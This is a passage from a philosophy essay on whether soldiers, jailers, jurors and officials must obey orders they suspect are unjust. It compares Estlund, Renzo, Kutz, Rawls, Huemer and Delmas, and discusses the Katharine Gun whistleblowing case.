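| Killing him and others like him would prevent many more deaths and injuries | There would be no great bloodshed if Nukraine didn't resist |

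The figure of 0.45 is the average number of victims per invader, so fewer than 45 percent of the invaders may have harmed anyone. If those who did any harm had three victims each, they made up only 150,000 of the million, or 15 percent. A smaller share helps Estlund's argument, but soldiers also cause harm together. If it takes five people to aim, load and supply a gun, all five contribute to each death, and Frowe holds that people who contribute to a threat can sometimes be legitimate targets.

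The argument doesn't depend much on the exact figure. Suppose an invader spends 300 days at the front, and for ten hours in total he is about to shoot someone. He is an immediate threat for about 0.14 percent of that time, yet armies normally treat enemy soldiers as targets whenever they find them. So if Nukraine followed the Restrictive View, it could hardly fight.

Some revisionists may be willing to accept this. Renzo says that Fabre and Anna Stilz think people may fight for political goods such as self-government only if losing them would probably lead to deaths and injuries. Fabre and Stilz would then apparently have to tell Nukraine to surrender. Estlund also quotes McMahan's remark that moral constraints may make it impermissible for Ukraine to achieve all its just aims, although McMahan does not go as far as claiming a duty to surrender.

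Renzo answers that losing self-government harms people's vital interests, which gives Nukraine a reason to fight without giving any weight to obedience. Estlund asks where ordinary morality between individuals attaches such importance to deciding things together. Renzo suggests that it does so in families. He thinks a person might be permitted to kill, as a last resort, someone who used violence to stop him from deciding with his family where to live or how to raise the children.

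The family case is less convincing when it is made more like Nukraine's. Most Crushian soldiers had no reasonable choice about invading, so the attacker in the family case should also be acting under threat. Many people would doubt that a father may kill a man whom a gang has forced to stand at the door, just so that the father can keep his say over where the family lives. If they still think Nukraine may fight, they have to explain why a country's independence justifies killing people who attack under threat when a family's independence doesn't.

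The Nukrainian case doesn't show that an *order* can justify killing, either. Estlund tries to show this by asking whether a civilian could defend Nukraine on her own initiative. Perhaps she couldn't, because the society should decide whether to fight. Renzo agrees, but thinks the right to decide belongs to the people, who keep it even without a legitimate state. If Crushia had already destroyed Nukraine's government, the Nukrainians could still decide to resist, even though nobody could issue them a binding order.

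Unlike Jose's country, Nukraine is also the just side. Estlund therefore turns to the case of the incompetent invaders, who would soon leave even if nobody resisted. A soldier knows this, but his commanders reasonably believe the country will be lost unless it fights, and they order him to shoot. Estlund says that if a mistaken order has no authority, the soldier commits murder by obeying.

Critics might answer that the order at least partly excuses the soldier. Estlund replies that an order doesn't mean the soldier would suffer for disobeying, and that this soldier isn't ignorant of the facts. Critics might instead say that killing under orders is a lesser wrong than killing without them. But that gives the order some moral force, and they would need to explain why that force can never be enough to make the killing permissible.

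This is a fair challenge, but Estlund has made the case easier by changing the victims. The incompetent invaders chose to take part in a war of aggression. The soldier objects that killing them is unnecessary, not that they have done nothing wrong. Someone could think that an order settles a doubt about necessity and still deny that it justifies killing a villager who never threatened anyone.

### Obeying in order to do less wrong

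Authority might also bind a soldier because it helps him treat his victims better. Adil Haque argues along these lines in *Law and Morality at War* (2017), applying Raz's service conception to the laws of war. These laws restrict whom soldiers may attack but do not cover whether to go to war. They forbid attacks on civilians but not, in general, attacks on enemy soldiers.

Haque argues that soldiers on both sides should follow these laws because their own judgments about targets are unreliable, especially when they are frightened or angry. A soldier in a just war who follows the laws will kill fewer people wrongly. A soldier in an unjust war has no legitimate targets, but Haque thinks killing innocent civilians is worse than killing innocent soldiers, so the soldier commits less serious wrongs by sparing civilians.

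Parry and Viehoff accept that this sort of argument can give a soldier a reason to follow a rule, but they deny that it removes the wrong. In their example, a private and a general mistakenly believe that their war is just. The private will kill fewer people if he lets the general choose the targets, say six instead of ten. Obeying is better, but his duty is to kill nobody, and the six can complain that he killed them.

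They call the general's authority over the private *remedial* because it only makes up for a failing that doesn't cancel the private's duty. For comparison, they describe a lifeguard who skipped the training session that would have taught her where a hidden sandbank lies. Three swimmers are drowning. She reaches two of them by following directions from a man on the beach, but the third drowns. She was right to follow his directions, but she still wronged the third swimmer, because she could have saved all three if she had gone to the training. An ordinary passer-by who followed the same directions would have wronged nobody, since he had no duty to know about the sandbank.

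Parry and Viehoff also argue that Haque compares too few options. They describe an ambulance driver who gets overexcited on busy roads. He drives more safely if he obeys a radio controller, but more safely still if he ignores her and listens to soothing music. It would be odd to say he must obey her because that is better than relying on his own judgment, when he could do better than either. A soldier might likewise do better to follow the ban on attacking civilians except in very clear cases, and a soldier in an unjust war might do less wrong under a rule that took account of how many people each attack would kill.

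Haque could answer that frightened soldiers would abuse any rule with exceptions. That is plausible, but he would have to show that this is true of soldiers on both sides, whose moral situations are very different. Parry and Viehoff suggest a better explanation of why both sides should follow the same rule. If each army spares the other's civilians partly because the other does the same, a shared rule can protect people whom neither army would otherwise have spared.

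They add that a law can be worth having even if it lacks authority. For example, if the ambulance driver is too lazy to put on his headphones, the controller should keep giving him directions. So their criticism isn't a reason to abolish the laws of war. But Haque's argument can't show that Jose had a duty to join an unjust war, because he would wrong fewer people by not fighting, however much he improved his choice of targets.

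### Who wrongs the victim

Kutz imagines that Jose later meets Hana, a villager whom he widowed or whose house he destroyed. He could tell her that his state was legitimate, that his president ordered him to go, and that he didn't know the war was unjust. But Kutz thinks Jose can't also say that he was justified and that she should direct her objections to his president.

Suppose Jose killed Hana's husband, and that he had looked into the war as carefully as Renzo requires without becoming confident that it was unjust. The three philosophers would describe what he did differently:

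| | Did Jose act permissibly? | Did he wrong his victim? | What happened to his duty not to kill him? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estlund | Yes, if the order had authority | No, the state did | It was never a duty in this case |
| Renzo | Yes | Yes | It kept its force, but he had to leave it out of his decision |
| Kutz | No, and refusing would have been wrong too | Yes | It conflicted with an equally real duty to obey |

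Renzo objects that on Estlund's account, once Jose has a duty to obey, nothing weighty counts against killing. This is unfair to Estlund, who can say that Jose had very strong *reasons* not to shoot and deny only that they added up to a duty. Renzo's better objection is that people use the idea of a duty to work out what to do. Someone who has promised to meet a student knows that he should miss the football match because the promise created a duty. If "duty" is only a name for whatever he ought to do in the end, it can't help him decide.

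Kutz compares Jose to Antigone, whose duty to bury her brother conflicted with the king's order. He thinks a soldier like Jose has both a duty to obey and a duty to resist, and that neither outweighs the other. He says philosophers who rank these duties are hiding the conflict.

Renzo's test for a real dilemma is whether each side would have a legitimate complaint if the agent decided against them. Sartre's young man, who must choose between looking after his mother and joining the Free French, faces a real dilemma because someone can fairly complain whichever he chooses. If all that kept him at home were a promise to water a neighbour's plants, the neighbour would have no serious complaint when he left to fight the Nazis. Renzo applies the test to a soldier who is justifiably confident that a war is unjust. The soldier's victims can complain if he fights, but Renzo doubts that his fellow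 citizens can legitimately complain if he refuses to help kill people he has good reason to think innocent.

This is convincing for the confident soldier, but Jose isn't one. If he refuses to fight because of a vague suspicion he can't support, his fellow citizens can complain that he ignored a legitimate decision without good grounds. If he fights, Hana can complain that he killed her husband. By Renzo's own test, Jose seems to face a dilemma after all. Renzo could say that Hana has no legitimate complaint about Jose's *decision*, only about what he did to her, but then he needs to explain why her complaint about the killing doesn't count in the test.

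### Regret, forgiveness, apology and compensation

Kutz thinks Jose's regret supports the tragic view. It would be disturbing if Jose learned that the war was unjust and felt nothing about the people he had killed. But regret doesn't require a tragic choice. The philosopher Bernard Williams described a lorry driver who runs over a child through no fault of his own. He will feel a regret that differs from a bystander's, because he was driving. Renzo concludes that Jose can regret what he did even if he had a duty to do it.

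Renzo also claims that Estlund's view leaves Jose with nothing to regret. The case of the lorry driver suggests otherwise, since he broke no duty and didn't wrong the child. If he can still feel more regret than a bystander, so can a soldier who only carried out the state's wrong. Regret is therefore compatible with all three views. But the comparison is imperfect, because the driver never meant to hit anyone, while Jose aimed his gun.

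Forgiveness separates the views more clearly. The child's parents might tell the driver that they don't blame him, but it would be odd for them to *forgive* him if he did nothing wrong. Kutz points out that Hana may choose to forgive Jose, which makes sense only if there is something to forgive. Estlund would have to say that she can forgive the leaders but has nothing to forgive Jose for. Renzo can say that her forgiveness of Jose makes sense, because he thinks Jose wronged her husband. Renzo's own argument is weaker. He argues that the lorry driver can apologise and so Jose's victims can forgive, but people often apologise for accidents that weren't their fault.

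On Renzo's view, Jose's apology would be unusual, because he would be apologising for something he still thinks he had to do. But a woman who gets a bleeding child to hospital by taking a neighbour's car without asking can sincerely say that she is sorry and that she would do it again. The neighbour will probably agree with her. Hana has no reason to agree with Jose, because the war that killed her husband was a mistake and achieved nothing that could justify his death. On Kutz's view, Jose doesn't have to ask her to agree. He can admit that he did wrong and add that refusing would also have been wrong.

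The woman who took the car should pay for any damage, even though she was right to take it. This supports Renzo's suggestion that a person can act permissibly and still owe something to whoever bears the cost, though he admits that Jose's duty to compensate is more controversial than Jose's regret. Estlund could answer that the state should pay, since it made the decision. A state can also afford to rebuild a village more easily than a retired soldier can. The disagreement matters if the state refuses to pay. If Jose wronged Hana's family, he has a reason of his own to help them, whereas on Estlund's view he may owe them no more than any other citizen of his country does.

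## Objecting, refusing, resigning and thwarting

If Jose had begun to doubt the war before he left home, he would have had options besides fighting or deserting. He could have told his commander, asked for other duties, left the army when his term ended or spoken to a newspaper. Jason has similar options with his prisoner. A good reason for one of these acts may not be a reason for another, because they differ in how they affect the court's decision and in whether anyone else can catch a mistake.

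| What Jason does | Does the court's decision stay in force? | Can others check his judgment? | How sure does he seem to need to be? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contests the order through official channels | Yes | Yes, before anything happens | Only sure enough to raise a serious doubt |
| Resigns | Yes, if someone replaces him | Only if he gives his reasons | Not very sure, if he gives notice |
| Refuses to guard this prisoner | Yes, if someone else will do it | Yes, his superiors can ask him why | Fairly sure |
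| Gives secret evidence to a newspaper | Officially yes, but publicity may defeat it | Yes, but only after the secret is out | Sure that the evidence is genuine and that the public needs it |
| Frees the prisoner openly and waits for the police | No, unless they recapture him | Yes, but only afterwards | Very sure |
| Secretly leaves a gate unlocked | No, unless they recapture him | No | Surest of all |

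The last column is a rough guide, based on how hard each act would be to correct. Suppose Jason has the confession letter but still thinks the man is 61 percent likely to be guilty. He has good reason to send the letter to the judges, because if he is wrong, he has only wasted their time, but he doesn't have good reason to unlock a gate, which would be harder to correct.

### Contesting an order

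Estlund allows that Jason may have a right, or even a duty, to contest the order before he carries it out. But if the court properly considers his protest and still upholds the sentence, Estlund thinks Jason must comply, because his right to point out mistakes doesn't include a right to have them corrected.

It is less clear what Jason should do while he waits for an answer. The political philosopher John Rawls, in *John Rawls on Civil Disobedience*, says a soldier doesn't have to carry out an inherently evil order while he appeals to a higher authority. An executioner who has appealed should presumably wait for the reply too, since she can't undo an execution. Jason would do much less harm by holding the man for another week, provided that the court answers by then.

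Estlund thinks a soldier's objections to a war usually matter more than a jailer's objections to a verdict. Soldiers may have information and arguments that a country needs before it can decide responsibly whether to fight. He accepts that letting them protest as freely as civilians would cause practical problems, but he warns that governments can use those problems as an excuse to silence political opponents. Silencing opponents also makes it harder to regard a government's mistakes as honest.

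### Whether every jailer may resign

By resigning, Jason can avoid holding the prisoner without interfering with the court's decision. Estlund accepts that Jason may resign with due notice, since nobody has to do the same job forever. But he doubts that Jason may resign on the spot to avoid this one order. If Jason may do so, so may each of his replacements. Then nobody has a duty to hold the prisoner, which is hard to reconcile with the view that the court's decision should stand.

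But allowing any one person to opt out doesn't always mean allowing everyone to opt out at once. A hospital can let any nurse opt out of an operation she objects to, as long as enough others are willing to take part. It can't let all of them leave once the patient is on the table. Jason's permission to resign could likewise depend on someone else being willing to take over.

The court also needs very few willing guards. Suppose a prison has twenty guards, and each has a 90 percent chance of resigning rather than holding this man. If they decide independently, the chance that they all resign is 0.9²⁰, or about 12 percent, so the court will probably still find someone to hold him.

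Resigning also largely avoids the unilateralist's curse. One mistaken guard can free a guilty man by unlocking a gate, but resignations can free him only if every guard resigns, and twenty guards who judge independently will almost never all make the same mistake. If every guard did refuse to hold a prisoner, the court would have good reason to review his case, though the guards might share a prejudice.

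Estlund could reply that he is asking who has a duty, not whether the prison can find staff. But a conditional permission also determines who has a duty, because the last willing guard would have to stay. That may be unfair to her if she objects as strongly as the others did. The prison could share the burden by drawing lots, but it would then have to force some guards to do what they think is wrong.

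Estlund also thinks an institution should humanely accommodate jailers who find an order deeply distressing, and perhaps excuse them without punishment. He thinks this concerns how to treat them and doesn't settle whether they had a duty to obey.

Resignation also usually does nothing for the prisoner. It may even make things worse for him if Jason was the only guard who would have kept writing to the court.

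### Refusing openly and evading secretly

Rawls distinguishes civil disobedience from conscientious refusal. He defines civil disobedience as a public, nonviolent and conscientious breach of the law, usually intended to change a law or policy. The protesters appeal to the majority's sense of justice and accept the legal consequences. They don't have to break the law they object to. For example, people who oppose their government's foreign policy might break traffic laws because they can't disobey the policy itself.

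Conscientious refusal means not complying with a more or less direct order. The person refusing isn't necessarily trying to persuade anyone, and may have religious reasons that most citizens don't share. Rawls mentions the Jehovah's Witnesses who refused to salute the flag. He calls it conscientious evasion when people hide their disobedience, as those who secretly broke fugitive slave laws did.

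If Jason tells the governor that he won't lock the cell, that is conscientious refusal. If he opens the gate in front of television cameras to protest against the courts, that would be closer to civil disobedience. If he leaves the cell unlocked and says nothing, that is conscientious evasion.

Rawls sets three conditions for civil disobedience in a nearly just democracy, though he allows exceptions:

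1. The injustice is substantial and clear, such as denying a minority the vote. Most tax laws don't qualify, because people need a lot of economic information to judge whether they are fair.
2. The protesters have made ordinary political appeals in good faith, and these have failed.
3. If many groups have equally good cases, they limit their protests so that they don't together undermine a just constitution.

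A single wrongful conviction fits these conditions badly, because Jason may not object to any law or policy. Rawls's account of the soldier is closer to his case. Rawls argues that a soldier may refuse an order if he reasonably and conscientiously believes that it plainly violates the moral rules of war, because his duty not to become the agent of grave injustice then outweighs his duty to obey. The requirement that the violation be plain is much like the courts' test of manifest illegality.

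Rawls expects critics to ask who decides whether these conditions are met. He answers that each citizen must decide, but by applying shared political principles rather than doing as he pleases. He compares citizens to scientists, who agree on a great deal without a final authority over them. The comparison is reassuring about long public arguments over justice, but less reassuring in Jason's case, because scientists can repeat an experiment and a jailer may get only one chance to release a man.

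Openness helps with this problem. Rawls says that people who act publicly and accept punishment give others some assurance of their sincerity. He adds that it is hard to be sure even of one's own sincerity. A jailer who would free a prisoner only if nobody found out might have reason to doubt his own motives.

In *Expert Report for R. v. Breen* (2023), the philosopher Kimberley Brownlee considers a legal excuse for people who act from deep conviction, which the legal scholar Jeremy Horder applies to some conscientious objectors. She argues that it better fits certain kinds of civil disobedience, including non-violent climate activism, because these activists are willing to be seen and to bear the risks of their convictions. In her earlier *Conscientious Objection and Civil Disobedience* (2012), she challenges the usual liberal view that private objectors have the stronger claim to legal protection.

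Her argument gives good reason to think that open dissenters are sincere, but sincere people can be wrong. A jailer fooled by a forged letter might go to prison for his beliefs with a clear conscience. Openness helps more by letting other people examine the letter.

Sometimes openness would defeat the purpose. If a family had announced that they were hiding a fugitive slave, officials would have returned him to his owner. Jason could similarly say that the governor will lock the gate if he hears about the plan. But anyone who wants to avoid scrutiny can say that. The family had a further justification because the officials they were hiding from were enforcing slavery. Jason would have to show that the court's scrutiny, like those officials', is not worth having, which is hard if the court is fair.

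Brownlee also argues that when the formal duties of an office conflict with the moral responsibilities that justify the office, people should normally follow the moral responsibilities. Jason's formal duty is to hold whoever the court sends him. If his moral responsibility is to see that only guilty people stay in prison, he should refuse. Estlund would say that this responsibility belongs to the court and that Jason's is to carry out its honest verdicts. So Jason can apply Brownlee's principle only once he knows which responsibility justifies his office.

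### Jurors and officials who disregard the law

Huemer (2018), in *The Duty to Disregard the Law*, defends disobedience and focuses on jury nullification, in which jurors acquit someone they believe broke the law because they think punishing him would be unjust. In 1735, for example, a jury acquitted John Peter Zenger, whose newspaper had attacked the governor of New York. Zenger's lawyer had admitted that he published the articles, and the judge had told the jurors that it made no difference whether the articles were true.

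Huemer's argument is short:

1. It is normally wrong to cause other people serious, unjust harm.
2. Someone who broke the law but did nothing morally wrong doesn't deserve punishment, so punishing him is an unjust harm.
3. Jurors who convict him cause that harm.
4. So it is normally wrong for jurors to convict him.

Huemer compares the juror to someone whose friend is in danger. A violent gang asks you whether your friend is gay, and you know they will beat him up unless you say no. He is gay, but you should obviously lie. If you told the truth, you couldn't excuse yourself by saying the gang did the beating. Huemer thinks a juror similarly can't excuse himself by saying he only reported the facts and the state imposed the punishment.

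Critics of jury nullification object that it makes the law unpredictable and unequal, since two people who did the same thing could receive different verdicts from different juries. Huemer replies that police and prosecutors already use discretion about whom to arrest and charge, and hardly anyone calls this lawless. He also thinks it is absurd to punish one more person unjustly for the sake of equality, because imprisoning a tenth person under an unjust drug law doesn't help the nine already in prison.

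This is a good answer on behalf of the tenth defendant, but equal treatment also matters to victims. Huemer acknowledges that Southern juries in the United States sometimes acquitted people guilty of racist crimes because the jurors sympathised with the defendants. He replies that other people's bad reasons for acquitting don't make it wrong to acquit for good reasons. But some of those jurors presumably thought their reasons were good. A victim who needs the law's protection has a strong interest in jurors applying it even when they disagree with it.

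Huemer adds that jurors who are unsure whether a defendant did anything wrong should acquit, since punishing someone unjustly is much worse than failing to punish someone who deserves it. This argument is persuasive for drug possession but less so for violent crimes, where a wrongful acquittal may lead to more attacks.

The comparison with the gang also won't persuade someone who accepts Estlund's theory. The gang isn't making an honest attempt to do justice, so nobody thinks it has authority. Huemer can set this difference aside because he denies that laws, even democratic ones, give people any moral reason to obey them. Anyone who disagrees with him will want an argument that a fair court is like a gang.

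Jurors also have the legal power to acquit, which jailers lack. The verdict is theirs to give, whereas Jason would be setting aside a verdict that other people gave. So even a sound argument for nullification wouldn't show that Jason may free his prisoner.

Huemer applies his argument to other officials. He thinks police officers shouldn't arrest people for blameless offences, prosecutors shouldn't charge them, and judges should give them the lightest sentence available. But he adds that an officer who keeps refusing to make such arrests may lose his job to someone with fewer scruples, so the officer may have to decide whether to commit some injustices to prevent worse ones. Huemer thinks an officer whose job regularly requires serious injustice should probably look for a more just profession.

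### Disclosing secrets

Suppose Jason finds a classified police memo that clears his prisoner and gives it to a newspaper. Delmas (2015), in *The Ethics of Government Whistleblowing*, calls this "government whistleblowing", which means illegally obtaining and disclosing classified information about the state. She thinks such leaks, which she also calls "political vigilantism", are normally wrong in a democracy because citizens have a duty to respect how they have collectively divided power, including the power to keep secrets. The leaks differ from treason because the leaker wants to challenge how the state uses its power, not to weaken its defences.

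Delmas thinks government whistleblowing can still be justified under three conditions, which she treats as normal constraints and not as a strict test:

1. The state is hiding serious wrongdoing, or a policy that the public ought to know about and debate.
2. The whistleblower has tried lawful ways of making the information public, or has reason to think they would be useless.
3. The whistleblower takes care to limit the harm, for example by removing names and choosing a responsible newspaper.

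Edward Snowden, who revealed mass surveillance by the US National Security Agency (NSA), seems to fail the second condition because he didn't complain to his superiors first. Delmas defends him by pointing to Thomas Drake, who had complained about the agency's surveillance to his superiors, two inspectors general and congressional committees. Drake later gave a newspaper unclassified documents, and prosecutors charged him under the Espionage Act. They dropped those charges just before his trial, but Snowden had good reason to expect that official complaints would fail.

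Delmas argues that whistleblowers, unlike Rawls's civil disobedients, may stay anonymous because they stand to lose so much by coming forward. Anonymity is easier to accept for someone who leaks a document than for a jailer who unlocks a gate, because a journalist can check the document without knowing who sent it, but nobody can check an unknown jailer's reasoning.

The main objection to Delmas is that voters elect a government partly to decide what should stay secret. If each official may decide what the public ought to know, the official with the lowest standard for disclosure will decide for everyone. Delmas replies that past whistleblowers have mostly exposed things that clearly needed exposing, and that her other two conditions remove nearly all the remaining risk. This reply is too optimistic, because trying official channels doesn't improve someone's judgment, and even careful editors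 can't always tell which details will put people in danger.

She could give a better answer: a whistleblower claims less authority than a jailer who opens a gate. If Jason opens the gate, he decides what happens to the prisoner, but if he takes the memo to a newspaper, he decides only that other people should see it, and they can still conclude that the man is guilty. This answer is weaker for policies that depend on secrecy, since revealing them may be enough to end them.

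### Katharine Gun and the United Nations memo

Katharine Gun was a translator at GCHQ, Britain's eavesdropping agency. On 31 January 2003, she saw an email from the NSA about a plan to spy on members of the UN Security Council. The United States was then seeking UN authorisation to invade Iraq. According to Gun (2020), the Americans wanted to spy on the home and office communications of six diplomats and use what they learned to put pressure on them.

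Gun had signed a pledge never to disclose state secrets, but she took the email to the *Observer*, which published it in early March. She said she thought the plan was illegal under international law (Los Angeles Times, *Britain Drops Case Against Translator*). The police arrested her within days, and in November prosecutors charged her under the Official Secrets Act. She faced two years in prison. A few months later they dropped the case, saying they had insufficient evidence, although she had already admitted the leak. She said, "I have no regrets, and I would do it again" (Institute for Public Accuracy, *With Charges Dropped in U.N. Spying Case*).

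Gun knew about a particular operation and its purpose, and the public didn't. She had no such advantage over the officials who had arranged it, who also knew what was in the email, and she had no special knowledge of whether the war would be just. So in relation to her superiors, she was like a jailer who disagrees with jurors about evidence they have all seen, but in relation to the voters, she was more like Jason when he finds a prison log that the court never saw.

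This difference affects what Raz's theory implies. If the question was whether the operation was useful or should stay secret, her superiors were probably better judges than she was, so she should normally have kept her pledge. She could answer that officials who want a war are unreliable judges of what the public should know about their efforts to get one. She could make that argument without claiming to understand Iraq better than they did.

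For Estlund, the deciding question is whether anyone was properly looking after the justice of the war. Official deception is one of his warning signs, and using secret surveillance to win votes at the UN would make those votes weaker evidence that the war was justified. Publishing the email therefore gave citizens a reason to question whether any mistake would be an honest one. But this doesn't show that Gun had no duty of secrecy. Someone could believe that the British government had general authority over its intelligence staff and still think it lacked the authority to order them to help with this operation.

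The request also came from a foreign agency, the NSA. *Iraq Dirty Tricks Tale Gets Star Treatment But Big Questions Remain* (Just Security) quotes the journalist Martin Bright's view that the NSA official was in effect giving orders to British staff, apparently with GCHQ's consent. If so, any duty Gun had to help would have come from GCHQ, not from the NSA's request itself. The duty she broke was to keep the request secret, which came from her pledge and from British law.

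Under Renzo's model, Gun would need to be justifiably confident that her government had made a mistake. She could be much surer that the email and the plan to spy on diplomats were real than most soldiers can be that a war is just. She had less reason to be sure that disclosure would do more good than harm. If the officials knew that the operation was wrong, they weren't acting in good faith, and Renzo would say that an order to take part created no duty.

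Rawls's categories don't quite fit her. Refusing to help with the operation would have been conscientious refusal, but she went further, and she didn't announce the leak beforehand as a civil disobedient might. *Charting Dissent* treats whistleblowing as a kind of civil dissent distinct from both civil disobedience and conscientious objection. Still, she admitted what she had done and risked prison for it, and Brownlee values both in open dissenters.

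Gun has a good case under Delmas's first condition, because the public was debating the war without knowing how its supporters were seeking votes. The government could reply that states often spy on each other's diplomats and can't do so if the spying is made public. Giving one document to a newspaper also carried less risk than publishing a large collection unedited, which helps Gun's case under the third condition.

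Her second condition is harder to apply because it isn't clear that Gun had a channel inside GCHQ that would have worked, especially if the agency had already agreed to help. Bellaby (2018), in *The ethics of whistleblowing*, warns that when overseers also work in secret, nobody outside can see whether they are doing their job. That is a reason to doubt official channels in general, but it doesn't prove that a complaint from Gun would have failed. The *Observer* published the email about a month after Gun took it out of GCHQ, which might have been long enough to try a complaint first. But she couldn't have known she would have a month, and a complaint might have identified her before anyone else saw the email.

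If colleagues also saw the email and said nothing, Gun had some reason to wonder whether they knew something she didn't. But their silence was weak evidence that they thought the operation was acceptable, because the threat of prison could explain it just as well.

According to the New Statesman, the leak led Mexico and another country to distance themselves from a second UN resolution, and within weeks it was clear that there would be none. Gun had hoped for this, but she couldn't have known that President Bush would go to war without a resolution. The leak failed if only preventing the war could have justified it. But if she was justified because people needed the information to judge their governments, they had it as soon as the *Observer* published the email.
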